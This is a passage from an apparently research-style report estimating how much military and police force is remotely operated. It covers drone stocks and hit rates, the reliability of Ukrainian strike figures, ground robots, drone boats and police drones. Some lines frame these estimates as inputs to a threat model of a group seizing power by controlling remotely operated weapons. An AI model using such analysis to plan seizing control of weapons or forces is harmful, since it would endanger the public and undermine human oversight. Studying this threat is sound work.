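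This is an illustration, because nobody seems to have published the average wait. The result depends heavily on it.

| Wait between delivery and use | Stock at 4 million a year | Stock at 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 33,000 | 82,000 |
| 2 weeks | 153,000 | 384,000 |
| 30 days | 329,000 | 822,000 |
| 90 days | 986,000 | 2.5 million |

Even the stock of 153,000 drones is about three times the number of aircraft in FlightGlobal's directory. Adding it to the directory's total would make drones 75% of the sum, compared with 99% when adding 4 million. Converting the flow to a stock means that both figures count what exists at one time, but the sum still counts an FPV drone and a bomber as one aircraft each.

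The nearest thing to evidence on the wait in the table is the time from order to delivery, which comes before it. *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine's unique 1,800-item weapons store?* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukrainian units can order from a state online weapons store and receive items in stock in about eight days. *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that drones took nine days in July. Adding eight days in transit to two weeks with the unit would raise the stock from 153,000 to about 241,000.

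Little's law also assumes that units use drones about as fast as they receive them. Ukraine's figures for 2025 don't quite fit that. Three million FPV drones a year is about 8,200 a day, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025) quotes General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, as saying that each side was using 4,000–5,000 a day. A surplus of more than 3,000 a day would have left Ukraine with over a million unused FPV drones after a year. More likely, many drones broke or went to training, or Syrskyi's figure came from a time when deliveries were lower.

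An army at peace uses up few drones outside training, so it keeps the rest until they become obsolete. That may not take long, since Hegseth's memorandum refers to the "technological half-life" of drones and calls for new purchases in small lots every few months. But an army that bought 400,000 drones a year and kept each for a year would hold 400,000, more than twice the 153,000 held by a wartime army that receives ten times as many a year. The size of the stockpile matters more than the rate of production for a group trying to seize power.

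### What one FPV drone can do

An FPV drone usually carries a kilogram or two of explosive, about as much as a rocket-propelled grenade. It can kill a soldier or disable a vehicle, usually well under 20 miles from its pilot. Under its LASSO programme, the US Army is looking for slightly more capable loitering munitions that have a maximum range of 20 kilometres and can track a target before attacking it.

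Most FPV drones miss. Ukraine's drones hit 39,200 targets in September 2025 by crashing into them, according to Syrskyi's figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones increase targeting efficiency by 10.8% in September* (2025). If Ukrainian units were using 4,000–5,000 FPV drones a day, their hit rate was 26–33%. The true rate could be lower, because some hits came from other one-way drones.

Syrskyi's figures for November 2025 give a rate similar to the one for FPV drones. Ukrainian drones flew over 304,000 missions and destroyed or damaged 81,500 targets, or about 27 for every 100 missions. But the missions included reconnaissance flights, which lower the rate because they aren't meant to hit anything, and bomber flights, which can raise it because one flight can hit several targets. The similarity to the FPV rate could therefore be a coincidence.

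The hit rate is lower as a share of drones delivered. Three million FPV drones were delivered in 2025, an average of 250,000 a month, and 39,200 hits is 16% of that. Between a sixth and a third of FPV drones hit something, depending on whether one counts the drones that never took off. All of these rates are based on the Ukrainian command's own reports, and they describe trained crews facing heavy jamming. A crew that faced no jamming might do much better.

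### What one long-range attack drone can do

A Shahed-136 carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms, enough to wreck part of a building, and can fly well over 1,000 kilometres. Ukraine's long-range drones can fly more than 2,000 kilometres, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. Kryzhanivska reports that one hit a target almost 3,000 kilometres away in November 2026.

Ukraine's air force publishes the number of Russian drones it stops each night. The 2025 figures below come from Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces neutralize 128 of 154 Russian drones* and *Air defense neutralizes 97 of 115 drones launched by Russia against Ukraine*. The 2026 figures come from Костенко (2026), *Уночі ППО ЗСУ знешкодили 405 із 453 ворожих дронів*.

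| Night | Launched | Shot down or jammed | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September 2025 | 154 | 128 | 26 (17%) |
| 26–27 September 2025 | 115 | 97 | 17 (15%) |
| 12–13 September 2026 | 453 | 405 | at most 48 (11%) |

These percentages understate how often drones with a full warhead get through, because Russia also launches cheap decoys to distract the defenders. On the first night, only about 80 of the 154 drones were Shahed-type. If those drones made all 26 hits, about a third of them got through. On the same assumption, at most 24% got through on the second night. A "hit" means only that the drone struck something on the ground, which may not have been its target.

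Newer, jet-powered attack drones get through more often than older models. Ukraine was stopping only 55% of them in September 2026 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Ukraine's prime minister warned that Russia could launch 6,500 of them in November (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). If Ukraine still stopped 55%, about 2,900 would get through.

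### What Fedorov's 95% counts

Mykhailo Fedorov, who left office as Ukraine's defence minister in July, wrote on 26 September 2026 that "drones account for over 95% of battlefield strikes". The post, quoted in YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026), gives no counting method. Fedorov had a commercial interest in a high number because he was launching a network of private defence firms linked to a company he was founding.

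He has also given similar figures for losses, which differ from strikes because a strike can miss or merely damage a truck. In an interview published on 31 July, he said that drones caused about 95% of Russian losses along the front line, according to the Ukrainian news outlet NV. In June, while still minister, he had put their share of "enemy losses" at over 90%, according to *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far* (Oliynyk, 2026).

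Figures from other Ukrainian officials vary widely. A drone brigade commander gave the lowest ceiling for losses, saying drones account for up to 65% of Russian casualties (UNITED24 Media, *Ukrainian Drones Account for Up to 65% of Russian Casualties, Commander Says*). A presidential adviser said drones hit over 85% of frontline targets (Interfax-Ukraine, 2025, *Over 85% of targets on frontline hit by UAVs*). Zelensky's figure comes from a statement by the President of Ukraine (2026), and the defence ministry's comes from Hodunova (2026), *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*.

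| Date | Who gave the figure | Drones' share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Brigade commander Yurii Fedorenko | up to 65% | Russian losses | UNITED24 Media |
| October 2025 | Presidential adviser Oleksandr Kamyshin | over 85% | frontline targets hit | Interfax-Ukraine |
| December 2025 | Syrskyi | about 60% | strikes on frontline targets | Ukrainska Pravda |
| January 2026 | Security council | 60% (FPV drones alone) | Russian army losses | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |
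| January 2026 | Zelensky | over 80% | enemy targets destroyed | President of Ukraine |
| June 2026 | Fedorov | over 90% | enemy losses | Oliynyk |
| July 2026 | Defence ministry | about 90% | Russian targets struck | Hodunova |
| July 2026 | Fedorov | about 95% | Russian frontline losses | NV |
| September 2026 | Fedorov | over 95% | battlefield strikes | YAC News |

Kamyshin's 85% and Syrskyi's 60% are only two months apart, so the two men must have counted different things. The figures may differ because gunners often fire at a target without hitting it, which would give artillery a larger share of strikes than of targets hit. If Fedorov's 95% refers to strikes in Syrskyi's sense, drones' share rose from 60% to 95% in nine months. He more probably meant the ministry's count of verified targets, where drones' share was already about 90% in July.

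That count adds one for each target, whether it is a soldier, a lorry or a cheap drone. The ministry reported more than 1 million verified targets between January and mid-July 2026, including vehicles, command posts, air defences, ground robots and other drones. It said drones killed or seriously wounded 193,500 Russian soldiers over the same period, fewer than one for every five targets.

The counting system could also favour drones. Units record each drone strike and earn points they can exchange for more drones and other equipment. The records make the number of hits more trustworthy than a pilot's word, but the points give crews a reason to report everything they hit. Cameras rarely capture a mine destroying a vehicle at night. Calculating drones' share of hits also requires a count of hits by artillery, mines and rifles, which Ukraine doesn't appear to publish.

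A large increase in drone strikes is easier to show. The ministry counted 105,800 successful strikes in January 2026 and 200,218 in June. Having more drones could explain most of that growth, even if accuracy did not improve. At a production rate of 10 million drones a year, there were about 24 strikes in June for every 100 drones made that month, close to the 27 strikes per 100 missions in November 2025.

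### Estimates of casualties

Few casualty estimates come from outside Ukraine's government and armed forces. Hegseth's memorandum says that drones accounted for most of the casualties in Ukraine in 2025, but it gives no percentage, so the claim is consistent with both Fedorenko's 65% and Fedorov's 95%. It also gives no source, and the Pentagon may have relied on Ukrainian data. Hegseth was also making a case for buying drones.

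Drones very probably caused more than half of Russian casualties in 2025, and the proportion has probably risen since. There is no good independent evidence for the 95% figure. Nearly all the figures cover Ukrainian strikes on Russians. Russia has more conventional firepower than Ukraine, especially artillery, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. Drones may therefore cause a smaller share of Ukrainian casualties than of Russian ones.

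### Why a share of strikes isn't a share of capacity

Drones' share of strikes depends on which weapons an army chose or was able to use. OSW reports that Ukraine sees drones as a way to offset Russia's advantage in artillery and its own shortage of soldiers. Suppose drones make 95 of every 100 hits. If Ukraine then received enough shells to raise the other hits from 5 to 50, drones' share would fall to 66%, even though the number of drones and the number of targets they hit stayed the same.

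Counting strikes also leaves out most of what infantry does. A platoon that holds a trench for a month without firing makes no strikes, but it stops the enemy from walking through. Firsov, the soldier who estimated FPV production, says that only infantry assaults can take territory. Drones have shrunk Russian assault groups from 30–50 soldiers to 2–4, but Russia still has to send people. Fedorov plans for his robot network to take a Russian position without infantry within 12 months, which suggests that Ukrainian forces can't yet do this routinely.

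Artillery also still matters, although drones have pushed the guns back. As minister, Fedorov asked for newer 155 mm shells because older types lack the range to be useful from outside the zone where drones hunt the guns, according to Petrov, in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls*. Osborne, in *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*, credits artillery, combat aircraft and missiles with the targets that drones didn't destroy in 2025. Mines can stop vehicles or force them onto predictable routes, where drones can find them, but a count of strikes then attributes the loss to the drone alone. Laying and clearing mines remains among the most dangerous jobs for Ukrainian infantry, according to YAC News.

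Counting personnel gives drones a much lower share than counting strikes. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate drone branch, have 2.5% of the armed forces' personnel and make 35% of the hits on enemy targets, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*. If drones make about 95% of all hits, most of those hits must come from drone crews in other parts of the armed forces, who work alongside infantry and gunners.

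## How much of the world's armies and navies is remotely operated?

Remotely operated machines make up a very small part of the world's armies and navies. The world's armed forces have between 20 and 30 million people on active duty, depending on whether gendarmes and other paramilitary troops are counted. Ukraine, which probably uses more ground robots than any other country, had ordered 25,000 for 2026 by late April. If all of them worked at once, there would be about one for every thousand people in uniform worldwide, and most of the robots only carry supplies. Ukraine's drone boats have sunk warships, but every navy's large warships still sail with crews.

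### Troops, tanks and warships

China has the largest armed forces, with 2.035 million people, according to *Ukraine ranks among top 10 armies in world in terms of size*. That article reports a ranking based on the 2026 edition of *The Military Balance*, the yearbook Gertler also used. India has about 1.48 million, according to WorldAtlas' *The Largest Armies In The World*. North Korea has about 1.3 million, according to Tempo's *10 Largest Armies in the World by Active Personnel in 2026*, and the United States has a similar number.

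The yearbook's personnel figures count only people on active duty, and some are estimates, according to Our World in Data (2026), which republishes them. This leaves out many people in a country like India, which has nearly a million reservists. But a government has to call up reservists before it can use them, so active personnel are the better comparison for machines that are ready to use.

Tanks are harder to count because armies keep many of them in storage. Russia has spent years repairing Soviet-era tanks from its depots, and they can't fight until that work is done. Only tanks in active units belong in the denominator, but there seems to be no reliable, free worldwide total for them or for other armoured vehicles. NeoMam, a marketing agency that ranks countries by military equipment, says China has the most tanks, with 4,700.

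A tank has a crew of three or four, so China's 4,700 tanks need at most about 19,000 people inside them, which is less than 1% of its active personnel. If China converted every tank to remote control, the remotely operated share of its army would rise greatly when measured in vehicles but barely change when measured in people.

China has the most naval ships, with over 370 "battle-force ships", according to MiGFlug's *The World's Militaries, Counted*. This American term covers large warships, submarines and major support ships but not small craft, so the total would leave out drone boats, much as FlightGlobal's directory of aircraft leaves out drones. MiGFlug also counts 20 aircraft carriers for fixed-wing aircraft, which belong to six countries. Submarine fleets are growing. Forces News reports that China launched ten submarines between 2021 and 2025, with a combined displacement of about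 79,000 tonnes.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Most ground robots in Ukraine are small vehicles on wheels or tracks that an operator drives by video. Official documents call them unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). The state has signed contracts for over 22,000 of them since the start of 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). President Zelensky raised the figure to 25,000 in late April and called it a starting point, according to UNITED24 Media.

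Units had received only "thousands" of these robots when the ministry published its figure, including 2,069 through the state's online weapons store. *Ground robots*, a page on a personal website, puts deliveries at 2,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is higher than the 11,000–12,500 robots that the official statements imply were contracted that year. Some of the difference could be robots that brigades and charities bought themselves, but the page is a weak source.

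These numbers are all totals over a period. Nobody seems to publish how many robots are in working order at one moment, but the number of missions gives a rough idea. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports from ministry data that Ukrainian robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a soldier whose unit sent one robot on 18 trips in a month, totalling 88.5 hours on the move.

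If every robot were used as heavily as the one the soldier described, about 1,700 could have done all of October's missions. With trips taking nearly five hours, an average of about 200 would have been moving at any time. That robot was probably unusually busy, since others sit in workshops or wait for a route to clear, so the working fleet is more likely to be several thousand. The mission count also has weaknesses. It covers only successful missions, and units earn points for these, as they do for drone strikes.

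### What the robots carry

Few of Ukraine's robots carry weapons. The ministry describes the "overwhelming majority" of those under contract as logistics vehicles, followed by engineering vehicles and then combat vehicles, but gives no percentages. If logistics vehicles make up at least four-fifths, combat vehicles can't make up more than a tenth, because engineering vehicles outnumber them. A tenth of 25,000 would be 2,500 armed robots, or about one for every ten thousand people in the world's armed forces.

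Only a small part of what the ground robots do is combat. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion for ground robots, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). If the 2% held across the army, robots would have carried out about 630 combat missions in October. Drones made about 200,000 successful strikes in June, more than 300 for each of those missions. The months differ, and one brigade may not be typical, but neither could account for so wide a gap.

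Ukraine's ground robots completed 112,000 logistics and evacuation missions in 2026 up to early September (UNITED24 Media). Estimates of the share of frontline supplies they carry are 70% for one brigade (Lowy Institute), up to 90% for one regiment (Bidochko), and about 80% for Ukraine's forces overall (Small Wars Journal). The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026.

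These percentages apply to the last few kilometres. Trucks still bring supplies to distribution points in the rear, and at some of the most exposed positions heavy aerial drones deliver almost everything. Robots replaced ordinary vehicles on the stretch in between because Russian FPV drones had made it too dangerous for them.

The numerator excludes supply robots, as it does surveillance drones, because someone who seized control of a brigade's supply robots could leave its infantry short of ammunition and water but couldn't use the robots to shoot anyone.

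### Russia's ground robots

Russia has at least 32 models of ground robot, and Bidochko finds confirmed combat use for at least 20 of them. She judges that the programme is real but runs far fewer missions than Ukraine's. Russia doesn't appear to publish how many robots it has fielded, so the best evidence is the number Ukraine says it has hit.

*More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones had struck more than 3,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 by mid-September, including over 500 in August. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the year's count had passed 4,000 by late November. But the General Staff's separate tally, which goes back to 2022, stood at only 3,213.

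A total for the whole war can't be smaller than a total for one year if both count the same thing. The larger number may include robots that drones damaged but didn't destroy, or count the same robot more than once. Unless the General Staff is badly wrong, even the smaller number suggests Russia has sent several thousand robots to the front. Ukraine also claims these losses force Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs, which would mean Russia still has crewed transport it can use instead.

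### How long a ground robot lasts

The personal website puts a robot's typical life at seven or eight missions. A company commander in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one of them through an operator's mistake, which is about a quarter of the website's loss rate. Ukraine would have lost about 4,200 robots in October 2026 at the website's rate, twice as many as 25,000 new robots a year would replace, and about 1,050 at the commander's. Either most robots last longer than eight missions or deliveries have grown well beyond the contracts that Zelensky described in April.

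Losses can be far heavier for some units. The head of Tencore, a robot maker, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. That rate can't be typical, because if each of the 230 units that had ground robots by May 2026 lost two a day, together they would use up more than half of the 25,000 robots in a month.

A high loss rate may still be acceptable when the alternative is sending people. Bidochko describes a soldier who was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a journey of 64 kilometres. In another rescue, near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to cover about 12 kilometres each way. An FPV drone hit the robot, and the robot's operator briefly lost contact with it, but the wounded man survived.

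The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now do all its battlefield evacuations, but that doesn't make armoured ambulances unnecessary. A Ukrainian company that makes both kinds of vehicle argues that robots complement armour without replacing it (Mukhina, 2026, *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*). The company has a commercial interest in selling both, but Ukraine does have an 80% shortage of armoured vehicles for medical evacuation.

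### Positions taken without infantry

Ukrainian forces have several times attacked or held a position with no soldiers present. The best documented attack took place near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, in December 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) is based on interviews with officers of the Khartiia Brigade, which carried it out.

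Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including pilots, planners and support staff, and they launched about 30 drones. Some were ground robots with machine guns or explosive charges. Others were FPV drones, one of which carried an assault rifle, and larger copters that dropped munitions. Each machine had its own pilot. The brigade rehearsed the assault three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours beforehand. The attack lasted one or two hours, and infantry then moved in and secured the position.

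A US Army analysis, *Ukraine’s Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer 2025), counts more machines, over 50, perhaps because it includes surveillance drones that the officers left out. The operation therefore took two or three people per machine, and almost as many people in total as a small infantry company. The robots kept those people away from Russian fire but did little to reduce the number needed.

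Accounts of a surrender in the Kharkiv region in July 2025 differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that seventeen Russians came out after an FPV drone dropped into their trench and a ground robot fired a rocket, then broadcast a demand to surrender or die. But *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko) describes two prisoners, and quotes the Ukrainian commander as saying that his unit took the position without firing a shot.

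The brigade's own statement, in Espreso's *3rd Assault Brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots*, describes attacks by FPV drones and exploding robots before the surrender. The reports may mix up two operations, or the commander may have meant only the last stage. They agree that Russians surrendered to machines and then followed a drone to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them prisoner.

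| Date and place | Machines | People who supported them | Soldiers' part on the spot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, near Lyptsi | about 30, or over 50 | under 100 | moved in afterwards | position taken and held |
| July 2025, Kharkiv region | FPV drones and ground robots | no figure | took the prisoners at their own lines | surrender of 2 or 17 Russians |
| Late 2025, eastern Ukraine | one robot with a machine gun, and surveillance drones | no figure | none at the position | position held for 45 days |
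| July 2026, Kinburn Spit | one robot, landed by a drone boat | no figure | none | robot fired on targets |
| Autumn 2026, near Lyman | 28 armed robots | no figure | none | attack failed |

In April 2026 Zelensky announced that machines alone had taken an enemy position "for the first time in the history of this war", according to RBC-Ukraine's *No infantry needed. Ukrainian robots, for first time, capture Russian position* (2026). 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* notes that he didn't specify the operation. He may have meant the surrender of July 2025, which the unit's commander also calls a first, so we can't safely count his statement as evidence of another case. Kottasová and colleagues say the commander's claim is hard to corroborate.

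Nearly all of these successes come from the Ukrainian side, and the failed attack near Lyman is a useful check on them. The 28 robots carried grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, recounts that Russian drones defeated them. He thinks the loss won't matter much because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands. The reports of the attack came from Russian sources, which had an obvious reason to publicise it.

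### Drone boats in the Black Sea

Remotely operated craft have had a larger effect at sea than ground robots have had on land. Ukraine's naval drones had sunk or damaged more than a dozen Russian warships by early 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026). The drones forced Russia to withdraw the rest of its Black Sea Fleet from occupied Crimea. Some boats carry missiles and have shot down helicopters, and an underwater drone struck a Russian submarine.

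The campaign grew in 2026. The Sargan 3000, a type of drone boat, sank the Russian patrol ship Izumrud in July (Zoria, 2026, *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud*). In early September, drone boats struck the port of Sochi for the first time (Altman, 2026, *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi*).

On 12 September a Ukrainian drone boat, the Sargan 3000, sank a Russian drone boat. *World's First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success* (Sutton, 2026) calls it the first combat between two naval drones. *Ukraine Claims First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian boat used a machine gun, so it didn't have to destroy itself to win. The Ukrainian navy reported a second such victory in November.

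The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine wins first reported naval drone‑on‑drone battle in the Black Sea* reports that more than 100 Russian vessels were hit over the summer of 2026. The earlier count of a dozen or so is consistent with this much larger figure because it covered only warships and ended months before. "Vessels" can include tankers, tugs and ferries, and a hit may only damage one. Ukraine doesn't appear to publish how many drone boats it has or how many it loses for each ship it hits, so it isn't possible to calculate a success rate like the one for FPV drones.

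### American and Chinese drone boats

The US Navy has tested uncrewed boats in the Middle East since 2021, when it set up Task Force 59 there. Oliverio (2026) reports in *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* that American uncrewed systems in the region have since moved from exercises into an active war. CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations there. There is no well-documented case of an American drone boat sinking a warship in the 2026 war with Iran, and no clear public count of the boats in service. The Reaper's record in the same war is much better documented.

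China showed uncrewed boats and large underwater drones at its military parade in September 2025, but displaying a few examples doesn't prove that its navy has fleets of them with trained operators. China's drone boats have no known combat record, while its crewed fleet is large and still growing. According to Forces News, China launched more submarines than the US Navy between 2021 and 2025, by both number and tonnage.

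### Hulls and tonnes

A fleet's uncrewed share depends heavily on whether it is measured by number of vessels or by tonnage. Suppose a navy with 370 crewed ships buys 370 drone boats of one tonne each, about the weight of some that Ukraine has used against Russian ships. Half of its vessels would then be uncrewed, but if the crewed ships average 5,000 tonnes, the drone boats would make up only 0.02% of its tonnage. Together they would weigh less than a twentieth as much as the average submarine among the ten China launched (7,900 tonnes).

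Counting hulls overstates what remotely operated boats can do, because it treats each one as equal to a destroyer, which carries dozens of missiles, a helicopter and a powerful radar, and can stay at sea for weeks. But comparing tonnage understates it, since a small boat can sink a ship hundreds of times its weight. Tonnage is a better guide to the range of jobs a navy can do, such as escorting convoys, landing troops or shooting down aircraft far from home. The number of boats and the size of their warheads matter more for the narrower job of keeping an enemy's ships out of a nearby sea.

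No country publishes a full count of its armed drone boats, so their share of the world's navies can't be calculated by either tonnage or number of vessels. By tonnage, the share is certainly far below 1%. By number of vessels, it could be substantial for a country like Ukraine, which has few large warships.

### Searching buildings

Most ground robots can't move around inside a building because they run on wheels or tracks, which are cheap and easy to repair but perform badly on stairs and rubble. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade across obstacles that still stop robots. A small aerial drone can fly through an open window and look around, but it can't open a cupboard or move a mattress.

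Small groups of Russians often slip past Ukrainian positions into a town, and Ukraine needs soldiers to find them and clear them out, according to the Atlantic Council's analysis. An army can use drones instead if it is willing to destroy the building the Russians are in, but that doesn't work when the building also holds residents, hostages or someone the army wants alive.

### Holding ground

The strongest evidence that a robot can hold ground comes from late 2025, when one with a heavy machine gun defended a Ukrainian position for 45 days with no soldier there. Surveillance drones watched the approaches continuously and passed targets to the operator, according to Small Wars Journal, which puts the cost of such a robot at $10,000 to $30,000. People had to maintain the robot and resupply its ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times in total.

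The robot did only part of an infantry squad's job, because it couldn't dig a new trench after a bombardment, clear its own jammed gun or search the next wood. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry. Boyer makes a similar point about Lyptsi, where the machines drove the Russians out but soldiers had to secure and hold the ground.

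Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, agrees that robots already let the army move people away from the front and reduce casualties, but he thinks the technology can't yet replace soldiers in large numbers. The 45-day defence is consistent with his view, because it involved one robot at one position on a front of more than a thousand kilometres.

### Guarding prisoners

A machine can make people surrender, as drones did near Kharkiv in July 2025, because people obey a threat even when no soldier is present. It can also lead them along a road. But somebody still has to search prisoners for weapons, lock them up, feed them and treat the wounded, and those drones handed their prisoners to soldiers before any of that began. If a prisoner runs, an armed drone can only let him go or shoot.

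### Boarding ships

A navy can use a drone boat to stop a merchant ship by threatening to sink it. That may be enough for a blockade, since a captain who believes the threat will turn back. But checking a ship for weapons, arresting a smuggler or bringing the ship into port requires people to climb aboard, open containers, question the crew and take the wheel. There seems to be no documented case of machines doing these jobs without a boarding party. The closest is the robot that landed on Kinburn Spit, which only had to roll off a boat onto a beach.

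### Repairing damage at sea

Sailors spend much of their time keeping the ship working. They replace worn parts and clean filters, and after a hit they put out fires, close off flooded compartments and restore power. A drone boat has nobody aboard to do this, so a fault that an engineer could fix in ten minutes may end its mission.

That matters little for a one-tonne boat on a trip of a day or two, especially if it will blow itself up at the end, but much more for a ship that has to stay at sea for months. Designers can install spare engines and pumps, and other vessels can tow a broken ship home, but a large uncrewed warship that caught fire would have to rely on the equipment already installed on board.

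## How much police force could be operated remotely?

Police can apply very little force remotely today. Police departments fly thousands of drones, but nearly all carry only cameras, and an officer still has to be there to arrest anyone. The main exception is Haiti, where a task force of police and foreign contractors has killed more than 1,200 people with explosive drones since March 2025.

### Police and paramilitary numbers

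There appears to be no official count of the world's police officers. Governments report their numbers to the United Nations, but Our World in Data's *Police officers per 1,000 people* covers a different number of countries each year and ends in 2015. A UN analysis for 2006 put the median country at about 300 officers per 100,000 people. China and the United States are both closer to 200. If the world average lies between those two rates, there are about 16–25 million police officers for the world's 8.2 billion people, which is not far from the number of people in the world's armed forces.

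The United States had about 650,000 police officers in 2025, based on FBI figures of 90,178 assaults on officers and 13.8 assaults per 100 officers, reported by the local news site Hoodline (2026). The FBI counts full-time sworn officers on the payroll at the end of October. Agencies report voluntarily, so the true number is probably somewhat higher. Statista's *Number of full-time law enforcement officers in the United States* (2024) gives a peak of about 709,000 between 2004 and 2022.

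The best available figure for China is an academic estimate of 212 police per 100,000 people in 2017, quoted in the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan*. That is about 3 million police, apparently including assistant police.

Paramilitary forces have military weapons and organisation but work mostly inside their own country. China's is the People's Armed Police, which Force Publique's *Gendarmeries of the World Directory* puts at 930,000 people. That undated figure includes firefighters and border troops, whom China moved out of the force in 2018, so the force is probably smaller now. The United States has no national equivalent, and its National Guard counts as a military reserve.

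| | Police | Year | Paramilitary forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16–25 million (rough estimate) | rates from 2006 to 2025 | no official total |
| United States | about 650,000 | 2025 | none at national level |
| China | about 3 million | 2017 | up to 930,000 (older figure) |

Adding these figures to a total for the armed forces could count some paramilitary troops twice.

### Drones that only watch

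In May 2018, 599 of America's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies, or about 3%, had drones (Center for the Study of the Drone, *Public Safety Drones Update*, 2018). The number is certainly much higher now, but there is no good recent count. A post on a drone owners' forum (mavic3usa, *POLICE DRONE PROGRAMS HIT 6,000 NATIONWIDE AS LEGAL CHALLENGES MOUNT*, 2026) repeats a headline figure of 6,000 programmes, whose origin is unclear. If it is right, about a third of agencies have a drone programme.

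In newer "drone as first responder" programmes, police send a drone ahead of the officers. According to CJTTEC, an American centre that evaluates police technology, a department places small drones around a city in advance and launches one as soon as certain calls come in. A pilot can fly it from a desk across town, and automation increasingly lets one pilot handle several drones at once.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to waive its usual rules before a department can send drones as first responders. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received such waivers under a faster process, according to *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026), an article for the digital rights group EFF. That total includes fire and emergency agencies, and some police departments with a waiver haven't launched a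 programme, so the number of police departments that send drones first is lower, probably in the hundreds.

Las Vegas has the largest police drone programme in the United States, with 75 drones and 13 rooftop launch sites, according to NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds*. Its police department has about 3,300 officers, or about 44 per drone. The drones made 10,000 flights in 2025, or 27 a day. If each flight lasted half an hour, then on average less than one drone was in the air, compared with several hundred officers on duty. Los Angeles, which has about 8,700 officers, approved a plan in February 2026 for 24 drones, or one for every 360 officers.

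These drones are used for surveillance, so they don't count as remotely operable force. MTAS (2026), a University of Tennessee service that advises city governments, surveyed police departments in the state and found that most working drones carry cameras, thermal imaging and obstacle avoidance. A police chief in San Diego County told inewsource (2026) that the "biggest benefit" of his new programme was better information for the officers responding on the ground.

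Ground robots are harder to classify. Most police robots are tracked machines for inspecting and disposing of bombs. They carry no weapon in normal use, but the arm they use to remove bombs can also hold an explosive charge. There seems to be no national count of police robots. San Francisco's police had about 2,000 officers and 17 robots in 2022, and 12 of the robots worked.

### Dallas and San Francisco

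In July 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman who had killed five officers and then barricaded himself inside a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, officers put about a pound of plastic explosive on the robot's arm, drove the robot close to him and set off the charge. This was the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot.

The robot replaced officers only for the last few metres of the assault. Armed officers had already trapped the gunman, who was alone, and kept him in one place while their colleagues prepared the charge. A robot that moves at walking pace and carries one improvised bomb would have been of little use against someone who could leave.

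In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were at risk and no other option would work. The police department said it had no plan to fit guns to its robots but might send one in with explosives. After a week of protests the board reversed itself and banned lethal use while a committee reconsidered the policy. The city's police never killed anyone with a robot under the policy, so the case is evidence about the politics of police robots rather than their capabilities.

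### Tear gas from drones

Israeli forces began dropping tear gas from drones on Palestinian demonstrators near the Gaza fence in March 2018. The drones reached crowds too far away for hand-thrown grenades, while their operators stayed on the Israeli side. The gas could scatter a group for a while, but the protests continued until the end of 2019. Soldiers behind the fence also fired live ammunition throughout that time, and Israeli forces killed more than 200 Palestinians. Most of the force therefore still came from soldiers at the fence.

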